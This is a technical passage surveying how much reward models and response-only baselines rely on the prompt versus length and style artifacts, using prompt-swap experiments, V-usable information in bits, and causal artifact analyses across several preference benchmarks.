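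If shuffling pairs solutions about pencils with a question about the speed of a train, every solution is wrong. The reward model has no correct candidate to prefer, and a careful human grader who marked the solutions against the displayed question couldn't identify the one that was right about the pencils either. The collapse under shuffling therefore shows that the Llama models use the question when they have one. Checking that a solution fits its question is part of judging whether it is correct, although Xu and colleagues present their results as evidence that reward models check for consistency instead of understanding the problem.

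The same applies to another test, which replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. This changed the smaller Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one, so its score should change.

Shuffling can also add noise to a ranking. *Poolwise* reports that changing the wrong prompt paired with a response moves the score about as much as changing the response. If the eight solutions to a problem each received a different wrong question, their ranking would partly reflect which question each one got. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether the solutions shared a question. A prompt swap on preference pairs should give both responses the same replacement prompt.

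### Finding a response's own prompt

*Poolwise* tests more directly whether reward models detect a mismatch between prompt and response, by holding the response fixed and comparing prompts. It uses the HelpSteer2 validation set, which has 519 prompts with two responses each. A reward model scores a response under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same set, called donors. The model succeeds if the response's own prompt gives the highest of the five scores, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

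Seven reward models succeeded on 88% to 99% of responses. Choosing donors of similar length or with similar wording made little difference. In a harder version, a language model wrote three prompts related to the original but with different requests. Between 94% and 97% of responses scored higher with the original prompt than with any of the other three, compared with 25% expected by chance.

A reward model might give some prompts higher scores whatever response follows them, so *Poolwise* repeats the test with every response replaced by one stock reply: "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." Against random donors, the original prompt then scored highest 19% to 21% of the time. This control is weak because any reward model would get about 20%. The stock reply has no prompt of its own, and the original and the donors come from the same set, so each is equally likely to score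 highest.

The control is more useful for the related prompts, because a language model wrote them and they could differ systematically from the originals. With the stock reply, five models chose the original prompt at the chance rate, but DPA chose it 43% of the time and a Skywork model based on Llama chose it 47% of the time. Part of these two models' success on related prompts therefore came from a preference for the original prompts. That preference can't explain all of their success, since both did far better with the real response.

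The models were less reliable when the replacement prompt was close to the original. When the replacement contained only part of the original question, six models gave 69% to 79% of responses a higher score with the original prompt (chance is 50%). When the replacement came from a different domain, they did so for 97% to 99% of responses. Reward models can evidently detect an answer to the wrong question much more easily than an answer that covers more than the user asked for.

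### Can the models still rank the responses?

A reward model can recognise the right prompt without using it to compare two responses. Suppose it gives the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 3 under their own prompt, and 1 and −1 under a wrong one. Both responses score much higher with their own prompt, so the model passes the donor test. But the reward gap is 2 in both cases, so deleting or swapping the prompt wouldn't change the model's pairwise accuracy. A model like this could produce both the donor results and the steady gaps that Mao and colleagues found.

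*Poolwise* also gives evidence on how far real models fit this description. It measures how much a model's score rises with the human helpfulness rating among responses to the same prompt. Scores and ratings are both in standard deviations. A value of 0 means the scores don't follow the ratings, and a negative value means they tend to fall as the ratings rise. The neutral prompt in the table is one fixed instruction that replaces every original prompt. HelpSteer is an older dataset with four responses to each prompt.

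| Reward model | HelpSteer2, own prompt | HelpSteer2, neutral prompt | HelpSteer, own prompt | HelpSteer, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Skywork (Llama) | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.34 | −0.13 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| ArmoRM | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| URM | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| DPA | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Every model's scores agreed less with the human ratings without the prompt, so none of the models behaves like the invented model above, though some come closer than others. On HelpSteer2, Tulu 3 retained about three quarters of its agreement, while URM retained about an eighth. Tulu 3's scores also fell least under a wrong prompt, by 1.09 standard deviations, compared with more than 3 for the other five models.

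On HelpSteer, two models clearly gave lower scores to the responses that people had rated higher. This may be because a helpful answer is more specific to its question, so it looks stranger than a vague answer when the question is missing. Random wrong prompts produced much the same pattern as the neutral prompt.

These results give less support to a prompt-free reward model than the experiment on QRM-Llama3-8B does. Both the reward models and the pairs differ, and either could explain the gap. Mao and colleagues used pairs from the model's own training data, where it may have learned to favour particular responses regardless of the prompt. *Poolwise* uses validation sets, although some of its models had also trained on related data. Running QRM-Llama3-8B on new pairs would help show whether the model or the choice of pairs explains the difference. The neutral-prompt results come closest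 to a prompt ablation on a reward model benchmark, but they measure agreement with ratings rather than pairwise accuracy.

The training objective also affects how strongly a model reacts to the wrong prompt. *Poolwise* includes small reward models trained on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, some to predict each response's rating and others with the Bradley-Terry loss. At 0.6 billion parameters, a wrong prompt lowered the rating models' scores by 2.51 standard deviations and the Bradley-Terry models' scores by 1.88. But the Bradley-Terry models picked the preferred response in held-out pairs more often (73% against 69%), so a stronger reaction to a wrong prompt does not guarantee better rankings. The Bradley-Terry models also passed the donor test for 91% of responses, even though their loss does not explicitly train them to detect a mismatch.

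### What reward models memorize

If a reward model has memorized a training pair, its preference may stay the same however the prompt is changed. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization by training the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset, with each preference pair in 20 of them. A pair's memorization score is the average probability that models trained on it assign to the human choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the score is 0.55, so the models trained on the pair get it right mainly because they have seen it.

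They then looked for features of the pairs that predict these probabilities. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the identity of the models that wrote the two responses was among the strongest predictors. The reward model's input didn't include their names, so it must have detected differences in their style and behaviour. This is plausible, since the classifiers of Sun and colleagues easily identified authors from text alone.

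The reward models learned to favour some authors and did much worse on unseen pairs in which people had preferred the response from a less favoured author. The drop was smaller for such pairs in the training data, which suggests that the models memorized these exceptions. Similarly, on new pairs the models tended to favour responses that were longer or did what the user asked, and they had to memorize many cases where people preferred a brief answer or a refusal.

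Verhoeven and colleagues did not remove any prompts, and they present these results as associations, so the study doesn't prove that authorship caused the scores. Favouring responses from certain models is partly reasonable, because people preferred some of the 21 models to others. But authorship can be inferred from the responses without the prompt, and it isn't useful when both responses come from the same model or when the models are new.

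Memorization can also involve the prompt. In the second dataset, where one model wrote all the responses to each prompt, a notable predictor was the education level of the person who gave the preference. The group with at most secondary education came almost entirely from a separate round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues think the reward models recognised this group by its prompts and preferences. A reward model that loses accuracy without the prompt may therefore have been using the prompt to identify the user rather than to judge which response answers it better. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend evaluating reward models on user groups and response-writing models absent from training, to keep such shortcuts from inflating scores.

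## Measuring in bits what length, text and prompt each contribute

Suppose a classifier picks the better response in 80% of pairs with the prompt and 65% without it. The 15-point difference doesn't show how confident the classifier was. It could reach 65% without the prompt by finding a weak cue in every pair, or by finding a decisive cue in 30% of pairs and guessing on the rest. Log loss can distinguish these cases because it depends on the probability the classifier gives to the better response.

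### From log loss to bits

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined how much information an observer with limited computing power can extract from an input. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, which for a preference pair in random order is whether the better response comes first or second. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of models, such as all the versions of one small language model that fine-tuning could produce. The conditional entropy is the lowest average log loss the family can achieve when it receives an input $X$:

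$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that model $f$ gives to the correct answer. Usable information, or V-information, is the drop in this loss when the family receives $X$ instead of an empty input $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

Using base-2 logarithms gives a result in bits. Without any input, a model can do no better than give each response in a randomly ordered pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Its loss is then 1 bit per pair, so an input can provide at most 1 bit per pair.

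A calibrated classifier that is always 65% confident is right 65% of the time. Its log loss is 0.621 bits when it is right and 1.515 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.934, so it extracts 0.066 bits per pair. The classifier with a decisive cue in 30% of pairs has no loss on those and a loss of 1 bit on each of the others. It extracts 0.30 bits per pair, more than four times as much, at the same accuracy. Every calibrated classifier with 65% accuracy falls between these two values. By the same conversion, the simple rule of picking the shorter response, which is right in about 93% of RewardBench's math pairs, would extract about 0.65 bits per pair there.

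Mutual information, the standard measure from Claude Shannon's information theory, sets no limit on computation, so encrypting a message leaves its mutual information with the answer unchanged, even though most readers could no longer use the message. Encrypting the text does lower its usable information, and decrypting it raises it again. Usable information can't be negative if the family includes models that ignore their input, but an estimate from real data can be.

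Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single examples. They fine-tune one model $g'$ on the inputs and another model $g$ on empty strings, then compare the two on held-out examples:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y)=-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y)+\log_2 g'[x](y)$$

This is pointwise V-information, and its average over the test set estimates the usable information. For a preference pair, it is 0.68 bits if $g'$ assigns the correct answer a probability of 80% and −1.32 bits if $g'$ assigns it 20%.

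### What one input adds to another

A prompt matters only in combination with the responses, so scoring each input separately and subtracting would be misleading. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead train one model on a baseline input and another on the baseline plus the new input. With the responses $R$ as the baseline and the prompt $P$ as the new input, the difference in loss is

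$$I_{\mathcal V}(P\to Y\mid R)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R,P)$$

The conditional method was designed to measure what the inner layers of a language model encode beyond the identity of each word. For parts of speech in the last layer of ELMo, an early language model, it gave 0.20 bits, while subtracting separate scores gave 0.16.

The difference would be far larger for preference pairs. A prompt alone gives no clue to which of two randomly ordered responses is better, so its separate score is zero even if it decides every pair once the responses are available. Similarly, on the inference dataset SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that BERT extracted almost nothing from the premise alone, about 0.57 bits from the hypothesis alone, and about 1.19 bits from both. The premise therefore adds about 0.62 bits to the hypothesis (calculated from the published averages for the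 three labels, treating the labels as equally common).

### Length in preference training sets

In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) turned these quantities into ten tests for datasets and applied them to preference data for training. They used T5-base, a small language model, as the model family. The whole input $X$ seems to include the prompt as well as the responses. The feature $\Phi$ is the difference between the responses' word counts. To create $\Phi'$, the input without that feature, they repeated the shorter response until it was as long as the other one. Each test compares an estimate with a tolerance of 0.01 bits. The table shows five of the tests on SHP, the Reddit collection, and the other five are their opposites.

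| Test | What it asserts | Quantity | Bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | The input is useful | $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)$ | 0.117 | pass |
| Applicability | Length alone is useful | $I_{\mathcal V}(\Phi\to Y)$ | 0.066 | pass |
| Sufficiency | The text adds nothing to length | $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y\mid\Phi)$ | 0.069 | fail |
| Exclusivity | Nothing useful remains without the length difference | $I_{\mathcal V}(\Phi'\to Y)$ | 0.031 | fail |
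| Necessity | Length adds something to the rest | $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y\mid\Phi')$ | 0.073 | pass |

Length alone provides 0.066 bits, more than half as much information as the whole input. A calibrated classifier that is always 65% confident could extract this much, and no calibrated classifier that extracts the same amount can be more than 65% accurate. The sufficiency test fails because the text still adds 0.069 bits once the model has the length difference.

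Length and the text beyond it therefore add up to 0.135 bits, more than the 0.117 bits in the whole input. This would be impossible with unlimited computation, because the length can be counted from the text. T5-base must compute the lengths from the text and apparently doesn't do so fully, so stating the length difference makes it easier to use, much as decrypting a message makes its contents easier to use. Zhang and colleagues note that a feature can even contain more usable information than the input it was computed from.

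The excess is only 0.018 bits, though, and the estimates appear to have errors nearly as large. The exclusivity and necessity figures add up to 0.104 bits, which should be the information in the original input together with its edited copy. A model can ignore the copy, so the sum should be at least 0.117. It falls short by 0.013, more than the tolerance. Imperfect training or truncation of the longer combined input could cause this.

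Repeating the shorter response is also a crude way to control for length. A model could detect the repeated passage and use it to identify which response was originally shorter, so some of the 0.031 bits in the exclusivity test may still come from length.

On HH-helpful, the helpfulness part of the HH-RLHF collection, length alone gave 0.037 bits and the text added 0.079. Length accounts for about a third of the combined information there, versus about half on SHP. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the length artifact is more prevalent in web data than in crowdsourced data. That may be right, but two datasets are weak evidence, and these two also differ in whether people or models wrote the responses.

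Zhang and colleagues used the pointwise values to find bad labels. They read the eight pairs with the lowest values in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and judged three mislabelled and three ambiguous. In one, a user asks for a fake license plate to avoid the police. The response labelled as better claims there are legal ways to get one, while the other asks whether the user is hiding. This pair's value is −1.92 bits, so the model gave the labelled answer a probability of only about 13% (assuming it would give 50% without any input).

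### Separating the prompt from the responses

The 0.069 bits that text contributes beyond length on SHP appear to combine the wording of the responses with whatever the prompt adds. To separate them, an analyst would subtract the log loss given both the responses and the prompt from the log loss given the responses alone. No published study appears to have done this on a reward model benchmark. Mao and colleagues also use information theory, but their prompt-free part describes the reward gaps of one trained model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports log loss on RewardBench, but only for models that receive the prompt.

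The test uses two copies of the same base model. The analyst puts the responses in each pair in random order and splits the data by prompt, then fine-tunes one copy on the responses with the prompt field empty and the other on the responses with their prompts. Both copies should have the same template, training pairs and tuning budget. The analyst stops training when log loss on a validation set stops improving, then records the probability each copy gives to the correct answer on the test pairs, averaged over both orders. The empty input doesn't require a third model because its loss is known to be 1 bit.

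The following invented example has four test pairs.

| Pair | Probability without prompt | Probability with prompt | Bits from responses | Bits added by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer against gibberish | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Refusal against help with a dangerous request | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Plain answer against a polished one to another question | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.74 | 1.42 |
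| Two similar essays | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.13 |
| Average | | | 0.11 | 0.53 |

Accuracy rises from 62.5% to 100% if the tie counts as one half. Measured in bits, the prompt adds nothing on the gibberish pair, which is already easy without it, and adds the most where the responses alone favor the wrong choice. It slightly lowers the probability of the better essay, though both copies pick it.

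A third classifier that receives only the length difference would separate the contribution of length from that of the text. If the losses were 0.95 bits for length, 0.88 for length and responses, and 0.60 for length, responses and prompt, then length would contribute 0.05 bits, the text 0.07 and the prompt 0.28. All three classifiers need the length difference as an input. Otherwise, the classifier that sees the responses without the prompt could miss length information just because it is bad at counting words.

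Log loss also penalises misplaced confidence. One of Fang and colleagues' reward models picked the preferred response in 66.5% of the human preference pairs in the PPE-P benchmark, but its log loss was 1.063. If that figure uses natural logarithms, as their training loss appears to, it is worse than the 0.693 from giving each response a 50% chance, and equals −0.53 bits of information. The same picks with 66.5% confidence in each would yield about +0.08 bits. Before comparing models, an analyst should therefore divide each model's reward gaps by the constant that minimises that model's log loss on validation pairs.

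### A simpler ratio

An analyst who has only accuracies can compute what share of the lead over guessing survives without the missing input. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, call this chance-corrected blind retention and use it to check whether questions about images require the image:

$$\rho=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{full}}-c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ is accuracy without the image, $a_{\text{full}}$ is accuracy with it, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. They tested a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on the multiple-choice questions in two benchmarks, BLINK and MathVerse.

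| Benchmark | With image (%) | Without image (%) | Guessing (%) | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The raw ratios make the benchmarks look alike because much of the accuracy on BLINK comes from guessing. After correcting for guessing, the model without the image keeps about a quarter of its lead over chance on BLINK and about two thirds on MathVerse.

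On preference pairs, guessing gives an accuracy $c$ of 50%. If accuracy is 65% without the prompt and 80% with it, the raw ratio is 0.81, and the corrected ratio, which subtracts $c$ from both accuracies, is 0.50. The ratio in bits also depends on how each classifier's confidence varies across pairs. If both classifiers have constant confidence, they extract 0.066 and 0.278 bits per pair, a ratio of 0.24, because information near 50% accuracy grows roughly with the square of the lead over guessing. If both instead find decisive cues in some pairs and guess on the rest, they extract 0.30 and 0.60 bits, which gives the same 0.50 as the corrected accuracy ratio. A claim that half of a benchmark's signal survives without the prompt should therefore specify whether the signal is measured in accuracy or bits.

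Ye and colleagues removed the images at test time without retraining the model, which corresponds to a prompt ablation. For a prompt-free baseline, the blind accuracy should come from a classifier trained without the prompt.

### Weak models, small test sets and values near zero

Both measures depend on the model used. T5-base extracted only 0.025 bits from UltraFeedback, and a calibrated classifier with that little information can be at most 59% accurate. The reward models that Qi and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback averaged 88% accuracy on its test pairs, and assigning 88% confidence to each of their picks would already yield 0.47 bits. The two studies may not have used identical pairs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A finding that the prompt adds little may therefore mean only that the chosen model was too weak to use it.

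Too little training data can also make the prompt look less useful than it is, because a model can probably learn to favour short answers from far fewer pairs than it needs to learn whether an answer fits its question. Ethayarajh and colleagues' estimate for SNLI levelled off at about 80% of its roughly 550,000 training examples, while RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in total. Training both copies on a large outside preference set would help. But usable information assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so the result would be a difference in log loss between two particular models, not the usable information in the benchmark.

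Overfitting lowers estimates in bits sooner than it lowers accuracy. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten epochs (passes through the data), the estimates were lowest at the end, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had assigned lower probability to correct answers before they began to misclassify examples.

Even with well-trained models, a small test set gives a rough estimate. For the classifier that is always 65% confident, the 95% interval on 150 pairs is about 0.066 ± 0.068 bits, which includes zero, although the interval for its accuracy, roughly 57% to 72%, is clearly above guessing. Narrowing the interval in bits to ±0.01, the tolerance in the data checklist, would take about 7,000 pairs. The bits added by the prompt may be easier to estimate, since both copies are scored on the same pairs and some of the noise cancels.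 A bootstrap over prompts is more practical than the general limit on estimation error that Xu and colleagues prove, which is too loose here. At 3,000 pairs, with probabilities between 5% and 95%, one of the limit's two terms alone allows an error of 0.43 bits.

The retention ratio becomes unstable when the full model barely beats guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero. InternVL3-9B, another vision-language model, beat guessing by only 2.6 points on one set of multiple-choice questions, and its ratio was −2.4, with an interval from −18.0 to 6.5. The ratio can be imprecise even when the lead is larger. MMVP is the closest case to a preference benchmark because each of its 300 questions has two options. On it, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 66% with images and exactly 50% without, so its ratio was 0, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.34.

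Estimates for subsets need particular care. Zhang and colleagues found that the rarity of a response's words provided only 0.006 bits on SHP as a whole, below their tolerance, but that it passed the test in certain specialised subreddits. Their estimates for six subreddits run from −0.086 to 0.029, so the positive ones may be partly noise. Averaging over one subset also doesn't give that subset's own usable information, because the model was trained on the whole dataset. If the model can't distinguish two subsets, a length cue that favours longer responses in one and shorter responses in the other may seem worthless in both.

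## Deciding whether an above-chance score is an artifact

Suppose a response-only baseline picks the chosen response in 65% of a benchmark's pairs, and the whole confidence interval is well above 50%. This score could have at least four explanations. The benchmark's builders may have produced the chosen and rejected responses under different conditions, which left a difference in style. Some rejected responses may have flaws that are visible without the prompt, such as code that crashes or an answer that contradicts itself. The responses may reveal enough of the prompt for the baseline to judge them against it. Or the annotators may prefer a feature, such as bulleted lists, whatever the prompt asks for.

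A difference introduced by the way the pairs were built is an artifact. Recognising broken code and working out the question from the response are abilities that a reward model should have. A preference for lists is an artifact if the benchmark is meant to measure correctness, but not if it is meant to predict what people will choose. All four can contribute to the same score, so sorting a sample of pairs by cause is more useful than giving a single verdict on the benchmark.

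### A causal graph with no place for visible quality

*RRM* takes a stricter view and treats every influence that ignores the prompt as spurious. In its causal graph, the prompt and the two responses together determine a contextual signal $S$, which is how much better one response meets the request than the other. The responses alone determine a context-free artifact $A$, such as a difference in length, bold type or stock phrases. The label depends on $S$ and may also depend on $A$. In simplified form,

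$$P(\text{first response preferred})=\sigma(\beta_S S+\beta_A A)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If $\beta_A$ is zero, the artifact had no effect on the labels.

*RRM* proves that ordinary preference data can't always reveal whether $\beta_A$ is zero. If $A$ always equals $S$, then a weight of 2 on $S$ and 0 on $A$ gives the same probabilities as a weight of 1 on each. For example, if the more helpful response is always longer by a matching amount, no number of pairs will show whether the labellers cared about length. A response-only baseline likewise can show that length predicts the label, but not that length caused it.

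To separate the two influences, *RRM* adds training pairs with responses borrowed from other prompts. It labels a response written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as a tie. Borrowed responses keep their length and formatting, so these features predict the label less reliably.

The definition of $A$ is a problem because it covers anything that depends only on the two responses. You can tell from the responses alone that gibberish and crashing programs are bad, so in the graph these faults can only fall under $A$.

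The added pairs may do less harm than this definition suggests. If the prompt is about cooking, a working program and a broken one are equally useless, so a tie is reasonable. A reward model can learn to score them equally in that case and still score the working program higher when the prompt is a request for one.

A model trained on the pairs that *RRM* adds can still rely on artifacts such as length. It could learn to prefer the response that fits the prompt, call a tie if neither does, and pick the longer one if both do. This rule matches every added label, and it is also right on 80% of the original pairs if the longer response wins 80% of them. It is therefore a counterexample to *RRM*'s claimed proof that training on the added pairs removes the influence of artifacts. The pairs did help in practice. When the retrained model picked the best of eight answers to each prompt, its picks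 averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 3,072 for the ordinary model's.

If everything under $A$ were spurious, removing its influence should not lower accuracy on sound test pairs. *RRM* reports RewardBench scores before and after adding the pairs. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same base model, Gemma-2-9B, in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*.

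| Experiment and training data | Chat (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary pairs | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 |
| Original, borrowed responses added | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 |
| Repeat, ordinary pairs | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 |
| Repeat, borrowed responses added | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 |

In the original experiment, accuracy on Reasoning fell by four points. *RRM* suggests that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain the lack of a gain but not a loss. The loss could have occurred if the method had also suppressed some visible signs of correctness. In the repeat, however, accuracy on Reasoning rose by more than eight points, while accuracy on Safety fell by nearly nine.

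Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the training pairs and a reward model that scores each response separately, whereas the original experiment's model takes both as input together. The results for individual benchmark sections evidently depend on these choices, so they neither confirm nor refute the assumption. Only Chat Hard shows a large gain in both experiments. The shorter response is usually right in that section, so a weaker preference for length would help.

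### Editing the suspected cue

If an above-chance score is an artifact of how a dataset was built, it should vary with the construction method. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models the options of multiple-choice items without the question. The best score was 58.5%, against about 25% for guessing, on HellaSwag, the only one of their three datasets in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. This suggests the models could tell whether a person or a model wrote an answer, but HellaSwag differs from the other two datasets in many other ways.

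Editing one cue gives a cleaner test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a case where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle without the question. The hidden question was which best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The model correctly picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle.

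This example covers only one item and one model, but the method also applies to preference pairs. If chosen responses tend to end with an offer of further help, an analyst can delete the offers and rescore the pairs with the already trained classifier. Deleting the offers doesn't change which response is better, so any accuracy lost came from the offers.

Ravuru and Srivastava found the opposite when they edited film reviews. Removing words of praise and blame hardly changed the classifier's predictions. Their formal definition of an artifact is even broader than *RRM*'s. It includes any attribute that changes the probability of a label, so "excellent" is an artifact in a positive review. But retraining the classifier to depend less on such words left its accuracy on one set of reviews almost unchanged, at 91.9% compared with 92.1%.

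The design of the editing test made its result likely, because a review that loses "excellent" and stays positive must contain other praise that the classifier can use instead. The experiment also covers only one classifier and one training run. Still, this kind of edit is useful for separating a phrase from what it conveys.

If a baseline favours responses containing "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," an analyst could replace that sentence with "Doing that would put people in danger, so no." A baseline that still favours the response is detecting refusals rather than relying on the stock phrase. Even a perfect refusal detector can't determine whether the request warranted a refusal, so a high score would still show that refusing was usually the right choice in those pairs.

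### Quality that anyone can see

An analyst can test whether a baseline responds to a visible fault by repairing only that fault. If the rejected program crashes because of a missing bracket, adding the bracket should weaken the baseline's preference for the other program. If the preference stays the same, the baseline was using something else, perhaps the style of the comments.

As a second check, human raters can see only the two responses, pick one and give a reason. If they pick the chosen response and point to a real error in the rejected one, the pair is easy for a legitimate reason. Such pairs belong in a test of general quality, but they don't measure whether a reward model can match a response to a request. An untrained language model judge can replace the raters more cheaply, though it may share the labellers' preference for long answers.

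Ma and colleagues explain reward models' success on their personalization benchmark by visible quality, since what individual users want overlaps with generally good advice. But they argue that this overlap is limited. The best reward model scores about 76%, while a model given the user's list of wishes scores at least 97.8%, and they attribute the gap to personal preferences that can't be inferred from surface cues.

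The gap shows that many pairs are much easier with the list, but not how the reward models got the other pairs right. If the 26 points above chance came entirely from a stylistic difference between the two sets of responses, the gap would be the same. The style classifiers also scored above chance, so this possibility is worth checking directly.

Ma and colleagues already have most of the data needed to test how well general quality alone separates the pairs, because their annotators rated every response for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The test would count how often the chosen response had the higher general rating, with ties counted as one half. A result near 75% would support the overlap explanation, while one near 55% would leave most of the reward models' success unexplained.

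The same annotators also rated how well each response met the user's personal wishes, so they may have given lower helpfulness ratings to responses that ignored those wishes. Helpfulness ratings from people who never see the list of wishes would be more reliable.

### When the responses give away the prompt

A judge that infers the question from "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and checks the answer has done much of what the test requires, even without the prompt.

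In a 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues found that language models given only the answer options beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also tested for memorization by giving the models each question with the correct answer in all four positions. Only a model that had memorized the correct letter could then do better than guessing, and the models almost never did.

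They then had the models guess a question from the options and answer it, which gave similar accuracy to choosing directly. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they examined 43 cases in which one model had reached the right answer through a question that the options could answer. The guessed question had the same meaning as the original in 42% of these cases.

Newer models are better at answering without the question. In the 2025 study, GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC this way. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the reasoning traces that three models produced on ARC. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts, eliminated false options, noticed what several options had in common, or guessed the question. When a trace included a guessed question, it matched the original in 83% of the successful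 cases and 9% of the failures. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success on partial input is not always a flaw.

That conclusion seems right, but the 83% figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A model might choose an option for a shallow reason and then invent a question to fit it. The invented question would match the original far more often when the option happened to be correct. The traces passed three standard checks of whether they reflect the models' answers, but Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the traces are faithful.

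The models in the 2025 study also had no labelled examples, whereas a fine-tuned encoder could reach the same accuracy entirely by learning patterns specific to the dataset. The finding therefore supports interpreting an untrained judge's above-chance score as more than an artifact, but it doesn't support the same interpretation of a trained baseline's score.

Whether a guessed prompt helps on a preference pair depends on how the responses differ. If both answer the same question and one gets it wrong, a judge can infer the question and check the answers. If they answer different questions, the judge can infer both questions but can't tell which one the user asked.

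Two recent methods make this distinction clearer. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, introduce FLIP, which scores a response by how well it reveals its prompt. A small language model reads only the response and infers an instruction that would have produced it. The score is the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one. These are the average accuracies of 13 small models on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%:

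| Subset | FLIP (%) |
|---|---|
| Focus | 59.6 |
| Factuality | 27.9 |
| Math | 27.2 |
| Precise IF | 23.3 |

FLIP does well on Focus because the instruction it infers from an off-topic response differs from the real one. On Math, right and wrong solutions usually suggest the same problem, so FLIP gives them similar scores. A factual error can occasionally change the inferred instruction. For example, answering "pandas" when asked which animal symbolizes the United States suggests a question about China.

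FLIP's 59.6% depends on the real prompt, which it uses in the final comparison. Guessing the prompt is least useful to a response-only baseline on Focus, where FLIP works best, because the baseline could infer the same instructions from the responses but could not identify which was the user's. On Math, where FLIP is close to guessing, a response-only judge can benefit from inferring the problem and checking the solution.

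A judge that sees all four responses together may be an exception. If the three rejected responses in an item all answered the same altered question, the chosen one would stand out to that judge but not to a baseline that scores each response by itself. In the 2024 multiple-choice study, models did better on ARC and MMLU when they saw all the options than when they judged each one separately, which suggests that they compare the options.

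In the second method, Lu and colleagues trained a decoder to predict a prompt's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, from features of a response. A response scores well if the prediction is close to the real prompt's embedding. The chosen response scored higher than a longer or more flattering rewrite of it in 87.7% of 300 cases, but higher than the rejected response in only 48.7%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 54%.

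Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that their score measures something separate from human preference. A simpler explanation is that the rejected responses also address the prompt and reveal it about as well as the chosen ones do. The decoder's result looks very different from FLIP's success on Focus, but Lu and colleagues took their test pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and from RewardBench 2's Math and Safety subsets. On Math, the only subset both studies used, both methods perform close to chance. Wang and colleagues left out Safety because the right response there is a refusal, which shouldn't follow the instruction.

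If a response-only baseline scored 65% on pairs where the decoder scores 49%, it would probably not be relying on chosen responses reflecting their prompts more clearly. It could still be inferring a shared prompt and checking both answers against it.

An analyst can test for that by editing the responses so that they no longer restate the question. For example, "9.9 is greater than 9.11" becomes "The first one", and the competing response becomes "The second one". Only someone with the prompt can still choose between them. If the baseline's accuracy falls on such pairs, the baseline was using the restated question or the facts stated with it. If accuracy doesn't fall, the baseline is using some other cue.

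### Preferences that labellers hold

Labellers may favour headings, confidence or flattery even when the content is the same. In *RRM*'s graph, $\beta_A$ is then above zero, so the cue causes the label and the link between them is not a statistical accident.

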